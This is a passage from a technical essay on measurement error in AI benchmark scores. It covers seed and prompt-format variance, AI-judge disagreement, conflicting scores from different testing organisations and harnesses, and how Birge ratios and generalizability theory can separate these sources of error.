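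|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.41 | 1.02 | 0.40 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.57 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 1.61 |

All ten models answered the same items, which makes the standard errors too large for this comparison, so ratios below one do not rule out an effect of the seed. The last two ratios still exceed the limit of 1.37 for ten results, so changing the seed must have shifted many answers in the same direction on those benchmarks. However, the models were still close to guessing on standard MMLU and solved fewer than 2 per cent of the MATH problems, so these ratios may not apply to more capable models.

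Wang's comparison of pairs of training seeds agrees with the table. If the seeds differed only by chance, about 5 per cent of pairs should differ significantly at the 5 per cent level. More pairs than that differed significantly on Natural Questions, and fewer did on HellaSwag.

Training ten models is expensive, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper measure in *Signal and Noise*. They used the benchmark scores of *checkpoints*, which are versions of a model saved at intervals during training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters, scores on ARC Challenge spanned 1.7 points. If the 30 scores behaved like independent normal draws, their standard deviation would be about 0.4 points, or 0.3 times the usual error. This figure is rough because each checkpoint develops from the one before, so neighbouring checkpoints are not independent.

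Heineman and colleagues also trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks with more variation between final checkpoints also had more variation between models. The squared correlation was 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Checkpoints can therefore identify the noisier benchmarks, but the two kinds of variation may differ in size, so a standard deviation from checkpoints cannot simply replace one from seeds in a Birge test.

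Researchers who train several models often train only three, which is too few to measure the spread. For normally distributed scores, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate with three seeds, from 0.60 to 2.9 times with five, and from 0.69 to 1.8 times with ten.

Three seeds can still show that scores vary more than their errors explain. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek reasoning models did much worse than the others, and the three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With the usual error of 1.4 points, $R$ is 3.2, above the limit of 1.73. But the confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 28 points, and it assumes a normal distribution, which a single failed training run would violate.

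Three seeds can also be enough when the difference between models is large and consistent. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) trained three models with three seeds each and reported seed and item uncertainty separately. One model predicted the reference texts best under every seed, by a margin more than ten times the half-width of its 95 per cent interval. When Pant and colleagues instead scored how closely generated text matched the references, they could not separate that model from the runner-up.

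### Prompt formats

The largest format effects come from *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026), which also varied how a model's answer was determined. The study tested 12 models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations, all at temperature zero. In 24 configurations, which combined four prompt formats with six option orders, the model wrote an answer. The other two used the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, after adjusting for length.

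The highest-ranked model, gemma4-31b, scored between 30.6 and 88.6 per cent. Even the least sensitive model varied over a range of 18.5 points. Parupudi's main table gives only the lowest and highest scores, but these set a lower limit on the standard deviation. For $N$ scores with a range of $D$, it cannot be less than

$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{2(N-1)}},$$

which is the value when all the other scores lie exactly halfway between the extremes. The usual error for 3,679 questions is at most 0.82 points. The Birge ratio is therefore at least 10 for gemma4-31b and at least 3.2 for every model, compared with a 95 per cent limit of 1.23 for 26 results.

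A random component would describe this variation badly. For ten of the 12 models, the score under Parupudi's standard configuration was within 1.5 points of the highest that any configuration produced. The other configurations mostly lowered the score, sometimes drastically. An error bar of ±10 points around 88 per cent would wrongly suggest that some reasonable configuration might give 98. (The standard configuration had one unfair advantage, because the right answer was always the first option on the 679 questions from TruthfulQA. Parupudi also repeated the main calculations without them.)

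The method of reading the answer appears to matter most. Under the standard configuration, the models answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly on average. Only 31 per cent stayed correct when this method changed, compared with 40 per cent across prompt formats and 60 per cent across option orders. But the two probability-based configurations also used different prompt wording, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the reading method from that of the prompt format.

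Some format changes also have a consistent effect when the scoring method stays the same. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in several established benchmarks without changing their meaning. For each group of alterations, they measured the drop from the original score to the lowest score in the group, then averaged it over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typing errors, split words and similar damage lowered the scores of all eight models by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of seven models by at most 1.2 points and sometimes raised them, but GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.7 points.

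Taking the lowest score in a group exaggerates the typical effect, since the lowest of several equally good results is low partly by chance. The small drops for paraphrases suggest that this bias is modest, so the losses from damaged words are mostly real. For most models, no alteration in the damaged-word group improved on the original score.

Extra spaces, quotation marks and blank lines around the prompt lowered scores by 0.8 points for GPT-5, 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. A $\tau$ measured on one model may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

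Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, explain why such effects are hard to treat as random. They write the result on item $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's true performance on the item, $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the wording $x_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. The full version adds similar terms for settings such as temperature and for context such as hidden instructions. An average score estimates true performance only if $s(x_i)$ averages zero over the natural ways of asking each question.

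A benchmark normally contains one wording per question, written by its developers, so repeated runs do not show how the score would change with other wordings. If the developers' style suits a model, every run benefits equally, and the Birge ratio cannot detect this shared error. People also make typing errors, so a score on carefully edited questions probably overestimates performance on what they actually type. The remedy is to measure and report the drop in score that typing errors cause, since widening the error bar in both directions would leave the score too high.

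### Scoring rules and AI graders

A change of scoring rule can change a result when the model's answers stay the same. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) collected answers from 12 models to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A strict rule that compared the text with a reference answer gave scores from 75.1 to 89.7 per cent. An AI judge gave scores from 87.2 to 94.8 per cent and ranked the models differently. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.27, but with only 12 models, the true correlation could be zero or moderately positive.

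In one of Pall's comparisons, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under the strict rule with 75.1 per cent, but tied for first with 98.0 per cent under a combined rule that accepted an answer if either method did. The combined rule changed 93 items from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, so the formula for two runs gives a Birge ratio of $R = \sqrt{93} = 9.6$. The combined rule can only raise a score, so this large ratio reflects a more lenient definition of a correct answer.

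When the answers are open-ended, two AI judges applying the same instructions can still favour different models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine judges score 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public benchmarks and one set of Anand's own. For comparisons between systems, the error variance of one system's average score is

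$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{J} + \frac{1}{nJ}\left(\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{repeat}}^2}{K}\right),$$

for $n$ items, $J$ judges and $K$ repetitions. The first term arises because systems find different items hard. The second arises because judges favour different systems, and the last combines judges' disagreements about particular answers with their inconsistency when they score the same answer again. With a single judge, more items reduce every term except $\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2$.

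This $\sigma_{\text{judge}}$ is an additive component that plays the role of $\tau$ for judges. Anand's results for an unlimited number of items imply values between 0.14 and 0.39 points on the five-point scale. For comparison, the median improvement in 60 published results that Anand converted to this scale was 0.28 points.

Suppose several judges from this panel each measure the difference between two systems on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational answers. The published variances imply a Birge ratio of about 2.7 if each judge's error is taken from the last term in the formula, and about 2.0 if it is taken from resampling the items, which gives a larger error. The resampling error is larger because it includes error from item sampling, which the judges share.

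Anand also estimates that a tester who uses one judge and resamples only the items would understate the uncertainty by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. That procedure gives a 95 per cent half-width of 0.34 to 0.49 points, whereas the smallest difference one judge can reliably detect with 30 items is 0.58 to 1.24 points. The understatement factor covers the whole error of a comparison, including item sampling, so it is not a Birge ratio.

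These figures depend on which models are used as judges. The panel of nine included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With unlimited MT-Bench questions, one judge could reproduce 60 per cent of the variance between systems for the full panel and 80 per cent for the six current models. Sending the same judge's requests through a different provider produced at most 5 per cent of the disagreement found between distinct current models.

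Judges agreed far more when Anand asked them to pick the better of two answers instead of giving a score. But a system's answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. A tester can remove the average effect of this consistent bias by presenting every pair in both orders. The bias also varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so a test that always shows the same side first can distort the ranking as well as the scores.

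Stored replies nearly spoiled Anand's estimate of judge inconsistency. The service that relayed the requests saved earlier replies and at first returned a saved copy for 99.8 per cent of repeated requests, so the judges appeared perfectly consistent. The same fault in a model's reruns would make the estimated rerun error almost zero and the Birge ratio very large.

### Why the studies disagree about the largest source

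Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of a model's variance to the wording of the prompt. Messing found a much smaller share in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, which used three AI judges on 141 items from AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models respond safely to dangerous requests. The wording alone contributed less than 0.5 per cent of the variance of the average score. Differences between judges, including their disagreements about particular items and how their scores changed with the prompt, accounted for 73 per cent.

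On MMLU, which needs no judge because it has an answer key, Messing found that the choice of items accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance, while all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7 per cent. Average accuracy under four prompt variants ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent.

The studies disagree partly because they count different things as prompt variants. Messing required variants to keep the same question, answer format and scoring method. Romanou and colleagues added typing errors to the question, and Parupudi changed the method for reading answers. The results are compatible if careful rewording has a small effect and the other changes have a large one. Romanou and colleagues found this pattern for most models when they compared paraphrases with typing errors.

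The studies also divide up different variances. Romanou and colleagues analyse single answers, and any item whose result changes between prompts adds to their prompt share, whether the result improves or worsens. They ran each prompt once, so this share also includes any rerun variation, and they describe the share as an upper limit. Messing analyses the average over all items, in which changes in opposite directions largely cancel.

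A small prompt effect shared by all items can move the average score more than a large one that varies independently from item to item. Suppose a single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.2, and half of this comes from prompt effects that are independent across items. On 2,000 items, the prompt then moves the average score with a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{0.1/2000}$, or 0.7 percentage points. Now suppose instead that the prompt shifts the whole score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The variance of this shift is 0.0001, which is 0.05 per cent of the variance of a single answer. But it equals the combined item-sampling and rerun variance of the average, and adding items does not reduce it.

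The Birge ratio depends on the shift in the whole score, so a source's share of single-answer variance, whether large or tiny, does not show whether the ratio is high. Messing's percentages are closer to what the test requires, but they apply only to the number of items in the study. With ten times as many items, the share due to judges would rise even if the judges disagreed exactly as much as before.

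Allowing for these differences, I think the evidence supports a rough ranking of how much each source of scatter moves a single model's score. Changing the scoring method or damaging the questions can move a score by many points, usually in one direction. On open-ended answers, the choice of judge often matters more than careful rewording of the prompt. Identical reruns usually vary by a point or two on benchmarks with several hundred items, and by much more on sets of 30. The ranking is least certain for the newest models, because most of these experiments used small or older ones and the few results for stronger models do not always fit it. GPT-5, for example, was unusually sensitive to paraphrasing.

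## Scores for one model from different testing organisations

When separate organisations test the same model, the prompt format, harness, grader and computing resources can all differ. Their scores are the nearest thing AI has to results from independent laboratories, and the scatter between them can reveal errors that no single team would notice. But few models have such a set of scores. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2 per cent had results from only one party.

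### A fixed threshold for disagreement

Evaluation Cards is a public tool that shows where published scores came from and where they conflict. It converts output from common harnesses into a single format called Every Eval Ever, copies results automatically from leaderboards, and accepts results from outside contributors. A program then matches the different names that sources use for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

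The tool flags a disagreement when the highest and lowest scores from different organisations differ by more than 5 per cent of the scale, or 5 points for a score out of 100. In 181 cases, at least two organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. The tool flagged 94 of these cases, or 52 per cent.

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores sampling variance. The table compares the threshold with a limit that depends on the rerun error, for two organisations that each run the model once on the same items. The table assumes that the model scores 70 per cent and that half the variance is within items.

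| Benchmark | Items | Rerun error, points | 95% limit for the gap, points | R for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench | 40 | 5.1 | 14.2 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (test set) | 12,032 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 12 |

On CyBench, about half of all consistent pairs of scores would differ by more than 5 points by chance. On MMLU-Pro, a gap of 1 point is significant, but the tool ignores gaps of almost 5 points. The tool's 5-point limit matches the threshold for significance on a benchmark with about 320 items. False alarms also become more common as more organisations report, because the tool compares only the highest and lowest scores. On a benchmark with 100 items, it would flag just over a quarter of consistent pairs and about half of consistent sets of three.

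Of the 166 models that at least two organisations had tested on MMLU-Pro, the tool flagged only six. The other 160 may still include many gaps of between 1 and 5 points, which are too large to be chance, so the low number of flags doesn't show that the scores agree well.

Some flagged gaps are far too large to be due to chance on any assumption. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. The usual error is too large for runs on the same items, but even with it $R$ is at least 5.8, whatever the middle score. The 95 per cent limit for three results is 1.73.

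Other flags may come from errors by the matching program. The tool lists two scores for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, 20.9 per cent from Hugging Face and 61.8 per cent from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 to 90 billion parameters, so these scores could easily belong to different models. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names by hand, the program had identified 98.3 per cent of models correctly but only 77.4 per cent of benchmarks. They warn that merging two distinct benchmarks would inflate the number of disagreements.

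The 52 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often organisations really disagree. Published settings rarely help to explain a gap between scores, because 96.5 per cent of the results were published without at least one basic setting, usually the temperature or maximum answer length.

### Gaps that come from the evaluation code

LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in 2023, is a well-known early case. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reports that the model scored 63.7 per cent on MMLU with evaluation code from Berkeley and 48.8 per cent with lm-evaluation-harness, a popular open-source harness. The weights were identical, and the 14.9-point gap came from differences in the prompt templates and in how the code extracted answers. MMLU has 14,042 items, so the standard error of each score is only about 0.4 points and $R$ is about 25.

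Masters and colleagues then looked for similar differences in newer software. In 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models, they found 37 cases where two programs would report different success rates, costs or times from equivalent evidence. None of the repositories reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. Some counted a crash as a wrong answer, while others dropped it. If a model solves 350 of 500 tasks and 25 of the other attempts crash, its score is 70.0 per cent when the crashes count as failures and 73.7 per cent when the harness drops them, and adding more tasks would not reduce this gap.

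Scoring rules can cause much larger differences. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, the pass rate in stored results fell from 34.2 to 13.3 per cent when Masters and colleagues changed the definition of a pass.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) shows how separate organisations could get different scores for the same model, although a single team produced all of its scores. The team tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The paper that introduced one of these, CyberMetric, specifies random sampling at a temperature of 1.0, but the script released with it in effect always takes the most probable token. For Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, the two methods gave scores 40 points apart. Of the 500 answers, 274 were right under one method and wrong under the other. A 40-point gap is a net change of 200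 answers, so the formula for two runs gives $R = 200/\sqrt{274} \approx 12$. If one organisation followed the paper and another followed the script, both could reasonably say they had used the official method.

Such ambiguity was common. The audit recorded nine settings for each of the eight benchmarks, and the documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of these 72 settings.

Some of the largest gaps came from simple faults. SecEval limits answers to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The harness marked the error messages as answers, which gave a score of 0.3 per cent. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4 per cent. On one CTI-Bench task, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000. Both were right, and the official rule ignores unreadable answers, so the score was 100 per cent. Counting all 1,000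 gives 0.2 per cent. An evaluator should discard scores like these, because widening their error bars would not make them useful measurements of the model.

In other cases, neither score is obviously the correct one. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7 per cent when it wrote its answers and 86.6 per cent when the harness chose the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9 per cent with the first method and 59.2 per cent with the second. No fixed correction could convert scores between the two methods, because it would have to raise one model's score and lower the other's.

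Berriche and colleagues also ran all the benchmarks through a harness that standardised these choices where possible. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Every shift of that size kept its direction in at least 97.7 per cent of 5,000 random resamplings of the questions, so the choice of questions does not explain the changes. But the new ranking is not necessarily correct, because the standard harness also involves debatable choices, such as using an AI judge to interpret answers.

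### What a score measures when the harness changes

SWE-bench Pro is a set of difficult software-engineering tasks. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) take two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 from a leaderboard published by the software company Morph. The model solved 45.9 per cent of the tasks with SEAL, a harness that is the same for every model, and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

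To calculate $R$, assume that each score comes from one run on the 731 tasks in the benchmark's public set and that the tasks are independent. The usual error is then 1.84 points for each score, and

$$R = \frac{55.4 - 45.9}{\sqrt{1.84^2 + 1.84^2}} \approx 3.6,$$

compared with a limit of 1.96. The true ratio is probably higher, because both runs used the same tasks. If half the variance is within items, $R$ is 5.2. With the within-item variances estimated earlier for SWE-bench Verified, it is between 6 and 7.

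The Particle Data Group's scaling would combine the two scores into 50.7 ± 4.8, and an additive variance component gives almost the same average and error. The interval just reaches both results, but the average describes no system that anyone can use. A programmer choosing Claude Code would want the score of 55.4, while someone comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with other models under the same conditions would want 45.9. Two scores also give very little information about how much harnesses vary in general, since the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation runs from 3 to more than 200 points.

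Zhang and colleagues argue that readers interpret such scores in three ways: as a property of the model, as a sign of progress on the benchmark, or as a property of the agent, meaning the model and harness together. They consider only the third interpretation well defined. On that view, the high $R$ shows that the average combines two different quantities, not that either error bar is too small. Enlarging the average's error would hide the difference between the two quantities.

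Some readers want to know how a model performs across all reasonable harnesses. For them, the error bar should include the effect of the harness. Measuring that effect requires several harnesses, chosen before anyone sees the scores and applied to every model. Zhang and colleagues propose such an experiment, which would divide the variance into parts due to models, harnesses and the interaction between them. If the interaction is large, some harnesses suit particular models, so there may be no single ranking.

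They also claim that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. The six leading models on SWE-bench Pro differed by only 4.9 points under SEAL, about half the 9.5-point gap between the two harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison exaggerates the importance of the harness because the leading models are bound to have similar scores and Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models. The paper's evidence from adding a search tool is also weak. The tool raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models and reportedly reversed the order of two of them. Such similar gains could reverse the order only if the two models were almost tied or if only one of them had the tool.

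The Holistic Agent Leaderboard provides a better comparison, because the same organisation tested each model with two harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent with one harness and 34 per cent with the other. With the usual errors, $R$ is again 3.6, even though the gap is more than three times as large as on SWE-bench Pro, because the smaller benchmark has much wider error bars.

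Averaging fails even more badly if one score is perfect. Suppose a model scores 100 per cent with a harness adapted for it and 70 per cent with the standard one. The perfect score would have a stated error of zero and receive all the weight, so the weighted mean would be exactly 100 per cent with no error.

Both scores would still be useful if readers treated them separately. The perfect score would show that the model can solve the whole test with suitable support, which matters to a safety tester who wants to know the most a model can do. The lower score would be fairer to compare with other models' results under the standard harness.

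The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that its international partners agree testers should evaluate whole AI systems, but how to measure the characteristics of a system rather than a model is still an open question.

### How independent the organisations are

Even when organisations measure the same quantity, their scores are usually less independent than results from separate laboratories. They use the same items, so any mistake in the answer key affects all their scores. Berriche and colleagues ran an automated checker on 998 cybersecurity questions where most models disagreed with the key, and it flagged the key as wrong on 238 of them. Many organisations also use the same open-source harnesses and reach the model through the developer's service. A fault in either can shift all their scores together without increasing the scatter between them.

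A developer can copy a competitor's score from another report instead of running the test, so some scores are not new measurements. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that developers had rerun the competing models under one set-up in only eight.

A copied score adds a degree of freedom but no new information. Suppose another leaderboard copied the 45.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and an analyst counted it as a separate result. $R$ would fall from 3.6 to 3.0, and the average would move towards the copied score, from 50.7 to 49.1. If all the scores were copies of one original, $R$ would be zero. An analyst should therefore trace each score to the run that produced it. Scores that match to the last decimal place are a good reason to suspect copying.

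*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) observes that developers tend to publish the benchmark results that show their models at their best. A missing score may mean that a developer never ran the test or kept the result private. The paper also notes that the same benchmark name can refer to tests run with different harnesses, and that scores from different releases of Terminal-Bench are not directly comparable.

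A developer can also select among runs of one benchmark. If it runs a test five times and publishes the highest score, that score will be 1.16 rerun errors too high on average. It will also vary less than the score from a single run, with a standard deviation of 0.67 rerun errors. If every organisation published its best of five, $R$ would typically be about 0.7, and the scores would seem to agree unusually well even though all were biased upwards.

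As with physical measurements, scores can also agree too well if testers stop correcting their set-ups once the results match the developer's.

Independent checks are scarcest for agent benchmarks, where the harness matters most. Reuel and colleagues found that 15.1 per cent of results on agent benchmarks were reported only by the model's developer, compared with 0.8 per cent on safety benchmarks.

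### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have come closest to a planned comparison between laboratories. Ten of them, including those of the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third joint exercise, in which several members tested the same models.

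In the cybersecurity part, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two openly available models, called Model E and Model F in the report, on the 40 tasks in CyBench and 79 from Intercode, an easier set of hacking challenges. To check that their set-ups were consistent, they began with a common baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then varied different settings.

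Three baseline scores for one model under the same settings are suitable data for a Birge test. The published analysis, however, groups results by model, benchmark and setting. Its statistical model has terms for the prompt, tools, temperature and token limit but none for the institute, so it cannot estimate how much the institutes' scores differed.

Even with separate scores from three institutes, the test could detect only large differences between them. Under one prompt, Model E's score on Intercode had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between attempts, which implies a rerun error of about 1.4 points for an average of ten attempts. Differences between institutes would need a standard deviation of about 5 points for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting them. Pooling both models and both benchmarks would reduce this to about 2 points on Intercode, if the differences in the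 four sets of scores were independent.

Fixing the settings in advance probably prevented some disagreements. Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F was hardly affected. The institutes attribute Model F's stability to other sampling settings, which limited that model to the more probable tokens at every temperature. (The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, apparently by mistake.) If each institute had chosen its own temperature, their scores might have conflicted for Model E but not for Model F.

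In the rest of the third exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore led the testing while other countries translated the tasks and marked the answers in their own languages, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. France and Korea also ran variations with different settings. This part of the exercise was therefore not a comparison between laboratories. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an earlier exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, but scores in French and Japanese measure different quantities. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that Korea and Singapore have also tested agents together for data leaks.

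The cybersecurity tests also used shared software, including a version of CyBench from the US institute. This removes many accidental differences, but the institutes also share any faults in the software or the tasks. The instructions for one Intercode task told the model to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed every time, and in at least one attempt a network fault stopped the agent from downloading a file it needed. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40 per cent of Model F's failures and 13 per cent of Model E's. Seah and colleagues say that the affected tasks could still be solved by other means, but that the faults may have lowered the scores. Three institutes running the same faulty tasks could agree closely on a score that is too low.

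## Finding the source of the excess and correcting the error bar

A large Birge ratio between two organisations' scores does not show which difference in their set-ups caused it. A tester who controls the runs can find the cause by changing one thing at a time and calculating a separate ratio for each change.

### One ratio for each layer

The model in the earlier 500-item example scores 70 per cent on average, with a rerun error of 1.18 points. Suppose a tester runs it five times under each of eight prompt formats, always on the same items, and the choice of format again shifts the score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 40 scores together give an $R$ of about 1.6, well above the 95 per cent limit of 1.18. But an unstable service that shifted each run at random, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, would give the same ratio.

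The tester therefore starts with the reruns. For each format, they compare the five scores with the average of those scores, using the rerun error as the stated error, and pool the eight chi-squared values. In the example this gives an $R$ of about 1, so identical runs vary no more than expected from the rerun error.

Next, the tester treats the eight format averages as eight measurements. The rerun error of a five-run average is $1.18/\sqrt{5} = 0.53$ points, while the averages scatter by $\sqrt{0.53^2 + 1.5^2} = 1.59$ points. The scatter is 3.0 times the rerun error, so the excess comes from the formats.

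| Comparison | Degrees of freedom | Typical R | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 runs together | 39 | 1.6 | 1.18 |
| Reruns within each format | 32 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| Averages of the eight formats | 7 | 3.0 | 1.42 |

If the reruns themselves had given a ratio of 1.5, the rerun error would be too small to use for comparing formats. The tester should then look for a cause, such as network faults. If the tester finds none, the observed scatter between reruns becomes the error for the next layer. A ratio far below one is also a warning, because stored replies make reruns look identical. The tester should also mix the order of the runs, because if each format ran on a different day, a change in the service would look like a format effect.

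The next possible source of variance is the harness. Suppose the tester repeats the experiment with a second harness and the average is 1 point higher. If the second harness used eight new formats, each harness's average has an error of $1.59/\sqrt{8} = 0.56$ points, and the gap gives an $R$ of 1.3, which is not significant. If both harnesses used the same eight formats, the format effects cancel from the gap, just as item difficulty cancels when runs share their items. Only the rerun error remains, which is 0.19 points for an average of 40 runs, and $R$ is 3.8. This second calculation assumes that each format has the same effect in both harnesses. The tester can check this by calculating the gap for each format and testing whether the eight gaps agree.

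The variance from the harness layer can be large. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models under six harnesses. Some harnesses suited particular models, and this interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the within-item variance is about 0.08, as on SWE-bench Verified, five attempts at each of the 89 tasks have a rerun error of 1.3 points, so the interaction alone would give an $R$ of about 2.8. The leaderboard's intervals include only rerun error, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing included the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

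### Three errors for the same average

Because the eight format averages have equal errors, the tester can estimate the additive component directly from the ratio:

$$\tau = 0.53\sqrt{3.0^2 - 1} = 1.5 \text{ points}.$$

Eight formats determine it only loosely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.9 to 3.2 points.

The average of all 40 runs is the natural score to publish. Its error depends on what the tester wants the score to describe.

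| Sources of error included | Calculation | Error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | $1.18/\sqrt{40}$ | 0.19 |
| Reruns and formats | $1.59/\sqrt{8}$ | 0.56 |
| Reruns, formats and items | $\sqrt{0.56^2 + 1.67^2}$ | 1.8 |

The 1.67 in the last row is the item-sampling error, $\sqrt{0.14/500}$. The tester left it out of the consistency test but must include it for any claim about questions beyond these 500.

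The second error is the external error that data evaluators use, since multiplying 0.19 by the ratio of 3.0 also gives 0.56. Multiplying the whole error bar by the ratio would be a serious mistake. The item-sampling and rerun errors together come to 1.68 points, and tripling that would give an error bar of about 5 points instead of 1.8. The choice of items did not cause the scatter between formats, so the scatter does not justify enlarging the item-sampling error.

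These calculations assume that format effects are the same for every item, but a format may help with some items and hurt with others. If these differences had a variance of 0.03 per item, they would contribute 0.77 points to the scatter of the format averages, and the shift common to all items would be about 1.3 points, not 1.5. The 0.56 would still be correct for these 500 items, because the observed scatter includes both effects. But a tester who used $\tau = 1.5$ to predict the scatter on 5,000 items would overestimate it, because the differences between items would mostly average out.

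The last row would also change if the tester had measured the between-item variance of 0.14 under a single format. In that case, 0.03 of the variance would be specific to that format, and averaging over eight formats would reduce that part, so the full error would be 1.6 points instead of 1.8.

### Crossed designs and generalizability theory

To separate these effects, a tester needs a *crossed* design, which tests every item under every format, with at least two reruns of each combination. Romanou and colleagues instead used a *nested* analysis, in which each item has its own set of alterations. A typing error in one question is a different change from a typing error in another, so the analysis cannot separate a shift in the whole score from changes to individual items.

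With $n$ items, $F$ formats and $K$ reruns, a crossed design gives an average whose variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_{if}^2}{nF} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nFK}.$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance between items, $\sigma_f^2$ comes from format shifts common to all items, $\sigma_{if}^2$ comes from format effects that differ by item, and $\sigma_r^2$ is the within-item variance. Each of these *variance components* shrinks only when the tester averages over more of whatever causes it.

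The formula comes from generalizability theory, which researchers in educational testing developed to measure how much a person's mark depends on the particular questions and examiners. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains its use for AI benchmarks. A tester first estimates the components in a "G-study", then puts other values of $n$, $F$ and $K$ into the formula in a "D-study" to compare designs before paying to run them. With only one run per item and format, the tester cannot separate the last two components.

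The table is a D-study for the 500-item example, with $\sigma_{if}^2$ set to zero. Errors are in percentage points.

| Items | Formats × reruns | Answers needed | Error without item sampling | Full error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 × 1 | 500 | 1.91 | 2.54 |
| 500 | 1 × 40 | 20,000 | 1.51 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 8 × 2 | 8,000 | 0.61 | 1.78 |
| 500 | 8 × 5 | 20,000 | 0.56 | 1.77 |
| 500 | 20 × 2 | 20,000 | 0.38 | 1.72 |
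| 1,000 | 10 × 2 | 20,000 | 0.51 | 1.29 |

Running eight formats twice each gives a smaller error than running one format 40 times, for less than half the cost. After that, further runs on the same items barely change the full error. Doubling the number of items reduces it much more.

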